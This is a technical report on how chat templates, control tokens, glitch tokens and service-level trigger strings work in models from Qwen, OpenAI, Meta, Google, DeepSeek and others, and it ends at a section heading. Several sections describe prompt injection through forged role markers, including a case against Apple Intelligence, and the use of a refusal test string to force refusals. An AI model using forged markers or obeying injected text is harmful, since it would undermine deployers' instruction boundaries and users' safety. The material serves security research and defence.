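# Control tokens and trigger strings in large language models: what has been found and how vendors handle them

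## How text, control tokens and chat templates reach a model

A control string is a string of characters that has a fixed effect on a language model or the software around it. Some control strings mark the end of a speaker's turn or the start of a message from the developer. Others switch a model's step-by-step reasoning on or off, stop a reply, or set off a safety filter. A language model receives text from the developer, the user and the documents it works on as a single sequence, and chat models from all the large vendors depend on control strings to divide that sequence into parts.

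Control strings create a security problem because most of them consist of characters that anyone can type, including a stranger whose web page the model will later read. The effect of typing one depends largely on tokenization, the step that turns characters into numbers.

### From characters to numbers

Language models read and write text as tokens, each with a numeric id. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, uses a vocabulary list and a set of rules to convert text to ids and ids back to text. It usually runs on a CPU before the model runs.

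Qwen3, a model family that Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2025, is a convenient example because its files are public and researchers still use it to study control tokens. Its tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pairs into longer units, in an order learned beforehand from a large body of text. As a result, common words become one token and rare ones stay in pieces. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts* documentation page, "tokenization" becomes "token" and "ization". English text averages three to four characters per token. Because every byte is also a token, the tokenizer can encode any text.

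Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 entries from byte-pair encoding, with ids from 0 to 151,642. Most of the ids above that range are reserved ids, meaning they belong to control tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure. Many developers call these "special tokens", and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) defines them as tokens with an assigned meaning that are "not used simply to represent text". One of Qwen's control tokens marks the end of a document, which is needed because its training sequences contain several documents. Another opens each turn of a conversation, and a third closes it.

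The model first uses each token's id as a row number in a large table, where it looks up the token's embedding vector, the learned list of numbers that represents the token. According to Qwen's configuration file for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the table has 151,936 rows of 4,096 numbers each, or about 622 million numbers in all. The row for the start-of-turn marker has the same form as the row for "Hello", and no flag in the table distinguishes it. A forum answer in *How to understand the special tokens?* likewise describes all of these tokens as just ids to the model.

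A control token gets its effect from training. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest that the reserved marker's vector can become a learned signal that a new turn with instructions has begun, because the marker appears only at real turn boundaries during chat training. A reserved id without such training has no particular effect. Qwen shipped 205 spare control tokens with its older Qwen-7B model and told developers to use them as they wished.

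### One conversation as a sequence of ids

Developers make a chat model by taking a base model, which continues any text, and training it further on conversations in one particular format. When the model is used, a chat template reproduces this format by arranging a list of messages, with control tokens, into the one sequence the model reads. Formats differ even between closely related models. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models (models whose parameters and tokenizer files anyone can download), compares two chat models built from the same Mistral base. One uses a pair of markers around each user message, while the other uses a marker with the speaker's role before every message. According to the guide, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

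Each message in the list has a role and content. The system role is for the developer's instructions, the user role for the person typing, and the assistant role for the model's replies. A tool role carries results from programs the model has called, such as a web search. Qwen's template writes each turn as a start-of-turn marker, the role name, a line break, the content, an end-of-turn marker and another line break. Markers that identify the speaker are called role markers.

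A contributor to Qwen's Hugging Face page for Qwen3-8B printed the ids for a very short conversation. The user writes "Hello assistant" and gets the answer "Hello user", then asks "How are you?" and gets "I'm good". After the template and the tokenizer, the model receives 35 ids in one unbroken row. Turn by turn, they are:

| Turn | Ids |
|---|---|
| the user's greeting | 151644, 872, 198, 9707, 17847, 151645, 198 |
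| the assistant's greeting | 151644, 77091, 198, 9707, 1196, 151645, 198 |
| the user's question | 151644, 872, 198, 4340, 525, 498, 30, 151645, 198 |
| the assistant's answer | 151644, 77091, 198, 151667, 271, 151668, 271, 40, 2776, 1661, 151645, 198 |

Sorted by function, the same ids look like this:

| Ids | What they stand for | Occurrences | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151644 | start-of-turn marker | 4 | template |
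| 151645 | end-of-turn marker | 4 | template |
| 872, 77091 | the role names "user" and "assistant" | 4 | template |
| 198, 271 | one line break, two line breaks | 10 | template |
| 151667, 151668 | markers that open and close a block of reasoning | 2 | template |
| all others | the words and punctuation of the four messages | 11 | user and model |

Only 11 of the 35 ids represent text that the user or the model wrote. The role names are ordinary tokens. (The "user" in "Hello user" has a different id, 1196, only because the space before it is part of the token.) Qwen3 uses the same start-of-turn marker for every role, so only the role name after the marker distinguishes a system message from a user message.

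The reasoning markers appear only in the last reply, where only two line breaks (the single id 271) separate them because that reply came with no reasoning. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that Qwen3's template drops the reasoning from earlier exchanges. A string's spelling doesn't reliably show how a tokenizer will treat it. Each marker is a single id in the sequence above, although the markers look like web-page tags and one commenter under that post supposed they would probably break up into several ordinary tokens.

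A system message would come first in the sequence, in the same frame as the other messages. But Qwen treats tool results as special user messages. Its template opens a user turn and wraps each result in a pair of tags. A web page that the model fetched therefore reaches it in a turn labeled as the user's, and only the tags distinguish the page from the user's own words.

To get a reply, the template adds the opening of an assistant turn, which the model continues one token at a time. In Qwen3, this opening is the three ids 151644, 77091 and 198. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model normally ends its reply by producing 151645. Qwen's configuration file lists this id as the stopping point, so the serving software (programs such as vLLM, Ollama or llama.cpp, which build the prompt and run the model) stops generation there.

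### Two encodings of the same characters

In many systems, the chat template produces text, which the tokenizer then converts to ids. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes the usual steps in engines such as vLLM. The software first renders the whole conversation, including markers, as one string. The tokenizer then searches that string for the text of control tokens and converts each match to a single reserved id. Next, it may normalise unusual characters. It then splits the remaining text into short pieces, such as words, runs of digits and punctuation, and uses byte-pair encoding to merge the bytes within each piece.

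The tokenizer searches the entire string for control tokens, but the string doesn't record which characters came from the template and which came from a user or a web page.

A user's message can contain the twelve-character text of Qwen3's start-of-turn marker, which developers call im_start. The tokenizer can encode this text as one reserved id, 151644, or as six ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues point out that both versions decode to the same bytes. The request and the log look identical either way, but the ids differ, and so do the embedding vectors that enter the model.

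Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note on the older Qwen-7B, gives both versions in full for a line of Python code that prints the end-of-document marker:

| Treatment of the marker | Ids for the whole line |
|---|---|
| as ordinary text | 1350, 9639, 91, 8691, 723, 427, 91, 82598 |
| as a control token | 1350, 445, 151643, 899 |

The longer version splits "endoftext" into "endo", "ft" and "ext", and merges the marker's outer brackets with the quotation marks around them. Qwen considers this the correct encoding for such a line because the programmer is mentioning the marker, not using it to end a document.

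The markers in the earliest chat template from Mistral AI, a French developer, were ordinary text: an opening bracket, the letters INST and a closing bracket, typically encoded as three tokens. A user who typed those characters could break the template. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes the fix in later versions, which gave the markers new ids and had the software insert them directly between separately encoded pieces of text. The argument is that users can then never inject a marker, because no string corresponds to these ids. Qwen made a similar statement about its own control tokens but qualified it with "in theory".

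The argument holds when the software encodes user text separately from the template, or turns off the search for control tokens while encoding user text, but it fails when the software joins everything into one string and then searches it. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that version 0.11.0 of vLLM turned marker text inside user messages and tool results into reserved ids. In their main experiment, the choice of encoding had a large effect on attacks against three of the four model families.

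### Prompt injection

A forged marker is the text of a role marker placed in a message or document by someone who does not control the template. Attackers can use it for prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the model was meant to treat as data. Most prompt injection needs no markers. A plain English instruction hidden in an email that an assistant has to summarise can be enough.

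In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the prompt. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* summarises the definition from NIST, the US standards institute, as a user entering a prompt that causes unintended or unauthorised actions. Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through something it reads on a user's behalf, such as a retrieved document or a tool's output. The user may be innocent and may never see the injected text. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, notes that an injection need not be visible to humans, as long as the model processes it.

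The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. The comparison is quite exact for forged markers. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that tokenizers which recognise control tokens in input text invite an equivalent attack. The comparison is looser for injections in plain language, because the tokenizer has worked correctly and the model has followed a sentence it should have treated as data.

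### Where control strings act

Control strings come in three kinds, which differ in where something first recognises them.

The tokenizer matches a control token's text against its vocabulary and emits a reserved id, as it does for Qwen3's start-of-turn marker.

A service-level string acts in software around the model, such as a filter or a check in the API, the interface through which other programs send requests. In September 2025, Anthropic's developer page *handle streaming refusals* included a long test string that makes the service refuse, so that developers can check how their applications handle a refusal. The reply ends with the same status code that the API returns when a classifier, a separate program that screens the output, cuts a reply short. Frichette observed on the security site Hacking the Cloud that an attacker who gets the string into a conversation can force refusals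 until someone clears the context.

Learned triggers are words or phrases that change a model's behaviour because of what it was trained on. Qwen3, for example, offers two ways to turn reasoning off. A developer can change a setting, which makes the template write an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, or a user can type /no_think in a message. The string /no_think is a learned trigger. It has no reserved id, and the tokenizer processes it as ordinary text. It works because Qwen trained the model on conversations that contained it, and nothing outside the model enforces the result.

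The kinds overlap somewhat in practice. The end-of-turn marker is a control token, but the model had to learn when to produce it, and the serving software also checks for its ID. Still, which component recognizes a string determines who can change its effect. A deployer can reconfigure a tokenizer in one line of code and a vendor can edit a filter overnight, but removing a learned trigger generally requires more training.

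### What counts as hidden

People often describe control strings as secret or hidden. Many of them sit in a file that anyone can download.

Vendors document some control tokens by publishing the string and explaining what it does. *Key Concepts* lists Qwen's end-of-document, start-of-turn and end-of-turn markers in a table and describes how training used them. Documentation can lag behind the files, though. The same page gives Qwen's vocabulary as 151,646 tokens, which leaves room for only those three control tokens, but the short conversation above contains the ids 151667 and 151668.

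Other control tokens appear in the published tokenizer file without an explanation, so readers have to guess their purpose. Even professionals can have to guess. In *Special Tokens*, a Hugging Face user, strangelex42, asked the developer T-Tech about eleven tokens in one of its models whose names refer to boxes, quads, images and video. T-Tech replied that it had inherited the tokens from Qwen's tokenizer and had not trained them, and that it thought only Qwen's vision models used them.

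An undocumented string appears in neither the documentation nor any public file. The label fits best when the vendor keeps the tokenizer and template on its own servers. Zhan and colleagues faced this limitation when they compared their Qwen3-8B results with earlier ones from a hosted API, whose tokenization outsiders could not observe. Learned triggers can be undocumented even in an open-weight model, because they add no entries to the vocabulary and so can't be found by reading the tokenizer file, as control tokens can. Researchers have to look for them by studying the model's behavior or examining its weights.

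## Which control tokens have been found, and how

Vendors have published most of the control tokens that outsiders know about, either in documentation or in the tokenizer files of open-weight models. People found the rest by reading undocumented files, measuring embedding vectors, prompting models to repeat odd strings, and noticing stray markers in replies. The choice of method depends on access. Anyone can inspect the whole vocabulary of an open-weight model, but outsiders can only send prompts to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude through an app or an API.

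### What the tokens are for

The simplest control tokens mark where a text begins and ends. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, begin_of_text opens every prompt in the open-weight Llama 4 family, and only the base models produce end_of_text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek calls its boundary tokens begin_of_sentence and end_of_sentence, which can mislead. The first appears once per conversation and the second closes each assistant turn, according to *DeepSeek-V4 Encoding*, a format description on Hugging Face.

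Developers mark the speaker in several ways. ChatML, an OpenAI chat format, opens each message with im_start, followed by the role in ordinary tokens. Qwen's markers have the same names. Llama 4 puts the role name between two markers, header_start and header_end. Mistral AI encloses only the user's message in markers, and the text after it, up to an end marker, is the assistant's. DeepSeek has separate User and Assistant tokens but none for the system message, which follows begin_of_sentence. Tencent's Hunyuan models also have one token per speaker, and their tokenizer file on Hugging Face lists hy_User at id 120006 and hy_Assistant at 120007.

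A format that writes its roles as ordinary text can gain a new role without a new token. OpenAI uses this in harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. A start token opens each message's header, which contains the role, and a message token separates the header from the content. OpenAI documents five roles, in descending order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A tool call's result has the tool's own name as its role. The model's messages also have a channel, which is "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls and "final" for the answer.

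OpenAI's sample reply to the question "What is 2 + 2?" is 36 token ids long. Seven are control tokens, three spell the words "analysis", "assistant" and "final", 18 contain the model's reasoning, and the remaining eight contain the answer meant for the user. The last id, 200002, is the return token, at which the serving software stops. Developers should replace it with the ordinary end-of-message token when they store the reply, so a correctly built history never contains it.

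Tool calls need markers because software has to pick them out of the model's output and act on them. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists six tokens for tool use in Gemma 4, an open-weight family. One pair encloses a tool's definition, another the model's request to use it, and a third the result. Another reserved token serves as a quotation mark around every text value in these blocks, so that braces, commas and normal quotation marks inside the value count as plain text.

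Llama 4 has no tool tokens. The model writes its calls as Python or JSON, and the results come back under a role named "ipython". DeepSeek-V4 uses both a reserved token and plain text. It wraps each call in tags that are plain text except for a reserved token, DSML, and tool results come back in plain tags within a user message. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4 Encoding*, the code that builds these prompts, merges tool messages into user messages before rendering them.

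Reasoning markers let software separate the model's reasoning from its answer. In Gemma 4, a think token in the system message turns reasoning on, and a pair of channel tokens encloses the reasoning. DeepSeek-V4's template turns reasoning off by putting the closing marker right after the start of the assistant's turn, so that the model goes straight to its answer. However, Google warns that the larger Gemma 4 models occasionally produce a reasoning block even with thinking off, and suggests adding an empty block to the prompt to prevent this. Mistakes with these markers can also affect safety. OpenAI, for example, did not train gpt-oss's analysis channel to the same safety standards as its final answers, and tells developers not to show it to users.

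DeepSeek-V4 also has control tokens that stand for whole tasks. When one of them follows a message, the model produces a short result for other software to use. The action token makes the model decide whether a question needs a web search, and the query token makes it write the search terms. Others make it write a title for the conversation, classify the subject of a question, judge how authoritative the sources for an answer need to be, or decide whether to open a web address the user mentioned. A written instruction could presumably do the same job with more tokens. DeepSeek sets maximum reasoning effort that way, with a paragraph of emphatic English at the top of the prompt.

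In a code editor, a model often has to fill a gap in the code rather than continue from the end. Fill-in-the-middle tokens label the code before and after the gap, and the model writes what belongs in between. *Token Injection*, by Ding, Xu and colleagues, lists fim_prefix and fim_suffix among OpenAI's tokens and puts them in the same category as the MASK token of BERT, an older Google model that learned by guessing hidden words.

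Images and sound contain no characters to encode, so placeholder tokens reserve their position in the sequence. Gemma 4's software replaces each placeholder with vectors that represent the image or recording. Llama 4 divides an image into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels. Meta's code inserts patch tokens, with more for larger images, and tokens that separate the tiles.

Many vocabularies also contain reserved slots that have no function yet, which let developers add markers later without changing the tokenizer. A DeepSeek tokenizer file on Hugging Face has numbered placeholders from id 128000 upwards, and Tencent's Hunyuan file has placeholders with almost the same names. OpenAI's harmony list explains seven of the eleven ids from 200002 to 200012 and omits the other four, which may be spare or may have undocumented functions.

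Most control tokens have brackets or vertical bars around their names, which the following table leaves out. The numbers are reserved ids.

| Vendor and format | Text boundaries, turns and roles | Examples with other functions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatML | endoftext, im_start, im_end | fim_prefix, fim_suffix (code); reserved_200000 (spare) |
| OpenAI, harmony | start 200006, message 200008, end 200007, return 200002 | channel 200005 (reasoning and other channels); call 200012, constrain 200003 (tools) |
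| Meta, Llama 4 | begin_of_text, end_of_text, header_start, header_end, eot | image_start, image_end, image, patch, tile_x_separator, tile_y_separator (images) |
| Google, Gemma 4 | turn (an opening and a closing form) | tool, tool_call, tool_response (tools); think, channel (reasoning); image, audio (media) |
| Alibaba, Qwen | endoftext 151643, im_start 151644, im_end 151645 | think 151667, /think 151668 (reasoning); vision_start 151652, image_pad, video_pad (media) |
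| DeepSeek | begin_of_sentence 0, end_of_sentence 1, User, Assistant | think, /think (reasoning); DSML (tools); action, query, title (tasks); place_holder_no_0 128000 (spare) |
| Mistral AI | s, /s, INST, /INST | TOOL_CALLS (tools); control_331 (unexplained) |
| Tencent, Hunyuan | hy_User 120006, hy_Assistant 120007, hy_EOT 120008 | hy_place_holder_no_11 120009 (spare) |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi-VL | BOS 163584, EOS 163585, im_end 163586 | im_middle 163601 (unexplained) |

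Each list applies only to particular versions. Earlier Gemma models marked turns with start_of_turn and end_of_turn. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* explains that these models had no system role because Google did not train them with system instructions. Llama's start_header_id became header_start in Llama 4, although Meta kept begin_of_text from Llama 3.1. Meta's developer site now also lists current models from outside the Llama family, such as Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer, alongside Llama 4.

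Some strings look like control tokens but aren't. Prompts for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, have capitalised tags in angle brackets around the conversation and the list of unsafe content. Meta notes that these tags are normal text that helps the model parse the prompt.

### Reading the files

For an open-weight model, the obvious place to look is the tokenizer file, which lists each added token's id, text and settings, including whether it is special. The file that Moonshot AI published for Kimi-VL, a model that handles images and text, lists the token im_middle at id 163601. The entry doesn't explain what the token is for, so a reader would have to find that out from the chat template or by experiment.

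Software that lists a tokenizer's special tokens can leave some out. In *How to understand the special tokens?*, a user loaded a Qwen tokenizer, requested all its special tokens, and got 13. The list omitted the end-of-document marker, one of the most important tokens in the vocabulary, although the tokenizer file listed it at id 151643 and marked it as special.

Code and documentation can also reveal parts of a vendor's private systems. DeepSeek says that only its internal search agent uses V4's developer role, and that its public API rejects messages with that role. Another role, direct_search_results, appears in vLLM's code for the same model but is not among the six roles that DeepSeek documents. Its name suggests a link to the search product but is only weak evidence of what the role does.

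In 2024, Apple gave developers macOS 15.1 Beta 1, a test version of its desktop operating system that included its new AI system, Apple Intelligence. The Reddit user devanxd2000 found files in the system folders, written in the plain-text data format JSON, that seemed to contain the AI's background prompts. *The Verge*'s Wes Davis found that they referred to the model as "ajax", the rumoured internal name of Apple's language model. It wasn't certain that the prompts were in use, and the blog post *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* raised the possibility that they did not directly produce what users saw.

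*macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, 2024) reproduces two of Apple's prompts. The one for rewriting email replies begins with a variable for the system role's special token and ends with a variable for the end-of-turn token. This shows that Apple separated roles with special tokens, but not how it spelled them.

The developer Evan Zhou then found how the tokens were spelled. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence in MacOS 15.1 Beta 1 is vulnerable* reports that one of the files contained templates for the final prompts and the tokens that separate the system role from the user role. Zhou tried to make Apple's text-rewriting feature answer him instead of rewriting his text. A plain instruction to ignore earlier instructions failed. He then used forged markers to end the user's turn early and add his own system message, and after some experimentation the feature answered. He had also changed his wording,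 so it is unclear how much the markers contributed. The result still makes it much more likely that the files belonged to the running system.

According to 9to5Mac's *Prompt injection attack on Apple Intelligence reveals a flaw*, the flaw arose because the tokens were in the files as plain text and the system did not filter them out of user input. 9to5Mac expected Apple to fix the problem easily before the public launch. Filtering seems more useful than hiding the tokens. A model that runs on the user's own machine needs its tokenizer there too, so a determined user can probably recover the tokens however Apple stores them.

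### Measuring embedding vectors

A tokenizer file shows that a token exists, but not whether the model learned anything about it. Vocabularies contain some tokens that rarely appeared in training. Researchers call these glitch tokens because models often respond to them with garbled or unrelated text. The most famous is SolidGoldMagikarp, which is in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

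Glitch tokens usually arise because developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data gets its own token, but if the string is rare or absent in the training data, the model almost never sees that token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced some extreme cases in StarCoder2, a code model whose tokenizer data is public. Several tokens came from one document that repeated a long piece of filler text to illustrate Java variable names. Several others, including a Swiss German word, came from a file of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect.

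Land and Bartolo, who worked at Cohere, wanted to find such tokens automatically. They first removed tokens they couldn't test, such as fragments of a character's bytes and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text. They identified the second kind by decoding each id to a string, encoding the string again and checking whether the same id came back. For the remaining tokens, they calculated an indicator from the model's embedding vectors.

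The indicator depends on the model's design. Besides its table of input vectors, a language model has a table of output vectors, which it uses to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Some models have "tied" embeddings, meaning that they use one table for both purposes.

For tied models, the indicator uses output vectors. At every training step, the model learns to give low scores to the tokens that did not come next. Tokens that never come next all receive similar updates, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. To find this direction, Land and Bartolo start with a set $R$ of $n$ tokens they already know to be unused, such as numbered spare slots, and average their output vectors:

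$$u = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in R} w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the output vector of token $i$. They then calculate each token's cosine distance from the average:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

The distance depends only on the vectors' directions, and a smaller distance is a stronger sign that a token is unused. For example, if vectors had only two numbers and the average were (−1, 0), a token at (−2, 0) would have a distance of 0 and look unused, while one at (0, 2) would have a distance of 1.

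For models with separate tables, there is a simpler indicator, the length of the input vector $v_i$:

$$L_i = \lVert v_i \rVert$$

A token's input vector changes only when the token appears in the training text, unless the developer uses weight decay, as many do, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at each step. The vector of a token that never appears therefore shrinks towards zero or, without weight decay, stays at its starting value, which is typically small. A small input vector thus suggests that a token was unused in training, and researchers can check for one without a list of known unused tokens.

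An indicator only ranks the tokens, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% on the model. They use three repetitive prompts that would lead a model to output almost any normal token, such as a long series of exchanges in which a device echoes its input. If the probability the model gives a token stays below 1% on all three prompts, they count the token as confirmed.

In a check on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is open, the indicators correlated strongly with how often each token had appeared in training. Running the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191. Testing only the top 2%, or 993 tokens, still found 175 of the 191, about 92%. Two versions of the output indicator that add a correction for a direction all vectors share brought no consistent improvement.

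The counts vary widely between models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |

Models with large vocabularies or borrowed tokenizers tend to have more glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same dataset, has very few confirmed glitch tokens. Qwen1.5, whose developers extended a tokenizer from OpenAI, has thousands. Vocabulary size isn't the only factor, since the two Gemma models have equally large vocabularies but very different counts. SolidGoldMagikarp was confirmed as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The developers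 of GPT-J and Phi-2 reused GPT-2's tokenizer, but their training data probably differed more from the data used to build it.

### Glitch tokens and control tokens

Glitch tokens and control tokens are easy to confuse because a model may fail to repeat either kind, but the causes are nearly opposite. A glitch token has little or no learned meaning because it rarely appeared in training. A control token, such as an end-of-turn marker, appears constantly in chat training and has a specific meaning, but few training examples quote it as a word.

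A researcher using only the repetition test would have mistaken a trained token in AI21's Jamba model for a glitch token. Jamba's vocabulary has 1,542 untrained special tokens and one trained one, startoftext. The embedding indicators clearly show that startoftext appeared in training, but in the repetition test the model gave it a probability of at most about one in a hundred million. This is probably because startoftext occurs only at the beginning of an input, so the model never has to produce it. Jamba's unusual architecture may also make its probabilities more extreme.

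Embedding vectors can help show whether training used the tokens that vendors leave unexplained. A reserved token is probably a spare slot if its input vector is close to zero, but training used it for something if the vector is as long as those of common tokens. For example, T-Tech said it had not trained the eleven tokens its model inherited from Qwen, and anyone with the weights could check those tokens' vectors for signs of earlier training.

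However, a trained vector doesn't prove that the vendor assigned the token a function. Land and Bartolo found that tokens such as mask, which they expected to be completely unused, had often appeared in models' training data. They think this probably happened because programming guides and code on the web mention these strings, and the tokenizer converted the mentions to reserved ids during training. A vector's length can show that a token such as Kimi-VL's im_middle is in use, but not what it is used for.

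StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks a token for one byte, 0xF1, and its tokenizer substitutes the end-of-document marker when that byte occurs in a text. A stray byte in a file can therefore put a control token in the sequence without anyone having typed the token's name.

### Asking a model to repeat strings

The repetition test also works without access to the weights, if the tester has a list of strings to try. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes such a test on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. The author downloaded the model's tokenizer and removed tokens with non-standard characters, which cut the list from 128,000 to 70,698. Using DeepSeek's inexpensive API, the author then asked the model twice to repeat each remaining token, with slightly different wording each time. A program saved every token that came back changed, and the author sorted the results by hand.

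Many of the odd tokens were pieces of longer words. When asked for CHANTABILITY, the model answered "MERCHANTABILITY", a word from software licences, as one would expect if the token occurs only inside that longer string. Perhaps a hundred glitch tokens came from languages other than English and Chinese, mostly Cebuano and other Philippine languages.

The model interpreted other tokens inconsistently. It read Nameeee as arrows, emoji or the letters "MR", and when asked who "John Nameeee" was, it took the name to mean John McCain or John the Baptist. It treated several more tokens as blanks, which it filled with any plausible word, with nothing, or with a copy of the previous word.

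The catalogue mainly adds to Land and Bartolo's work with observations of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. R1 sometimes read Nameeee and other glitch tokens as its end-of-thinking marker, so its reasoning broke off early and the model became confused. A glitch token can therefore have the effect of a control token despite having a different id and spelling. Land and Bartolo had seen a possible example in GPT-4o, where one rare East Asian character appeared to make the model end its text.

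DeepSeek's real control tokens also behaved oddly, but more consistently. Most behaved like blanks, but the thinking markers did so only when R1 was switched on, and V3 handled the end-of-thinking marker like any other token. That fits the idea that a control token's effect comes from training. The author guessed that control tokens and blank-like glitch tokens lie close together in embedding space, but hadn't measured the vectors. Jamba's startoftext suggests that this guess is wrong for markers in regular use, even if they seem to behave like glitch tokens.

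Readers of the catalogue pointed out gaps in it. The prompts put each token between quotation marks, and a quotation mark can merge with the characters next to it. One reader showed that _POSTSUPERSCRIPT is a single token on its own but splits into several after a quotation mark, so the model never received the token being tested. About 57,000 other tokens, 45% of the vocabulary, were left untested because they looked like garbage. Another reader noted that most of these would have decoded to normal text, because tokenizer files store bytes as substitute characters.

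### Watching hosted models

Testers of a hosted model often have no token list to start from, so Land and Bartolo took strings from public tokenizers. They asked each model to reformat a list of "passwords" in Python code, copying each one exactly. Some of the passwords were glitch tokens from a known vocabulary. If a hosted model can't copy them, it probably uses the same vocabulary or a closely related one.

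They tried this on two hosted Mistral AI models for which the company did not consistently publish tokenizer information. The "medium" model failed on strings that are glitch tokens in Llama 2. This fit a confirmed leak of an early version, which had suggested that Mistral AI derived the model from Llama 2 70B. The "large" model failed on typical glitch tokens from Mistral AI's own smaller models.

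During these experiments, the large model occasionally replied with two unrequested strings, TOOL_CALLS and control_331. Shortly before Land and Bartolo wrote, the tokenizer of Mistral AI's open-weight 8x22B model had confirmed that both were tokens. A model might well invent a tag about tool calls, but it is unlikely to produce control_331 by chance, so the match is good evidence that the large model shared at least part of the 8x22B vocabulary. Land and Bartolo do not report how often these replies occurred, and the purpose of control_331 remains unclear.

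The evidence on Gemini 2.5 is weaker. *Experimenting with Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and system tokens*, a set of anonymous notes from May 2025, examines a rumour that ctrl94 and ctrl95 enclose the model's hidden reasoning and that ctrl97 ends a message. The tokenizer wasn't public, but Google's API reports how many tokens a prompt contains and how many the model uses for reasoning. According to these counts, every string of this form was a single token. Typing one into a prompt had no special effect, though. The model could repeat it or discuss it piece by piece, and it didn't seem to change the amount of hidden reasoning.

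The strings did have an effect when the model produced them. The string ctrl94 hid the rest of the reply, and ctrl95 made the text visible again. The string ctrl97 stopped a streamed reply, but caused a server error if the reply was delivered all at once.

The notes' author concluded that the model never learned these strings. On this theory, Gemini has other reasoning markers, and software replaces them with ctrl94 and ctrl95 to mark what the API should hide. That would make ctrl94 and ctrl95 service-level strings. But the same observations fit a model trained on ctrl94 and ctrl95, if Google's software makes typed copies harmless after counting them. Outside testing can't show which explanation is correct.

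Stronger evidence of the markers' role would have to come from Google, whose developer forum offers only indirect support. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes outputs its internal thought process*, users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash complain that reasoning leaked into final answers. The leaks suggest that the separation between reasoning and answers sometimes fails, but the complaints don't show which strings are responsible.

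### What outsiders can't learn about a closed vocabulary

Nobody outside the vendor can list all the tokens in a closed vocabulary, so the repetition test needs candidates from another source, and a negative result is hard to interpret. Land and Bartolo took candidates for Claude from a tokenizer that Anthropic had released for Claude 2. Some caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, most likely because Anthropic had changed the tokenizer. According to a warning in its own software, the old one was inaccurate for Claude 3. But the result would have been the same if the Claude 3 models had kept those tokens and learned them properly.

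Outsiders also can't measure the embedding vectors, so they can't tell a control token that is in use from a spare slot, as they can with Jamba's published weights. A token count may show that a string is one token, but not which id the model receives or whether a filter changed the string first. Findings can also become outdated, because the vendor can replace the tokenizer or the software around it at any time without notice.

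Stray output doesn't reliably indicate how many control tokens remain undiscovered. DeepSeek-V4's task tokens, for example, produce search decisions and classifications that go to other software, so a person chatting with the model would be unlikely to notice them. They are publicly known because DeepSeek documented them. A closed service could contain similar tokens without any sign of them appearing in its replies.

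## Strings acted on by the service around the model

A company that hosts a language model runs other software between the model and its users. A request typically goes through a format check, and often a filter that reads the prompt, before it reaches the model. Another filter may read the reply as the model produces it. Any of these programs can compare the text with a stored string and stop the request if they match. The comparison can be a single line of code, and it works even if the string never occurred in the model's training data.

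A service can check text for an exact match with a particular string. It can also use a classifier, usually a trained model, to score each text and intervene when the score passes a threshold. Vendors can combine the two by making the classifier's software always treat a particular string as a violation. Outsiders see only the result, so they have to infer the cause.

### Telling the service from the model

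The format of the response is usually the best clue. As of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation distinguishes three sources of refusals:

| What refuses | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| a classifier that reads the reply during streaming | a response with the stop reason "refusal" |
| input and copyright checks in the API | an error with the code 400 |
| the model | ordinary text |

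Streaming means the API sends a reply piece by piece while the model is still writing it. Only a refusal in ordinary text comes from the model's weights. According to the documentation, each classifier refusal now also comes with a category, such as "cyber" for a request that could help a hacker, and a short explanation. This makes the cause easier to find, although the category doesn't show which words triggered the classifier.

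Sending the same string by another route also helps identify the cause. If a name stops a company's chatbot but the company's API returns it normally, the model's weights are probably not responsible. Separately trained models are unlikely to learn the same reaction to a long string of random digits, so if all of them stop at it, shared software is the more likely cause. A string that stops only one model may still be caught by a filter, since a vendor can set up its filters differently for each model.

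Changing the string slightly can distinguish an exact match from a classifier or a learned reaction. An exact match should fail when one character changes, while a classifier will often score a misspelled phrase about the same. If a reaction disappears without a new model release, it probably came from the service.

### Anthropic's refusal test string

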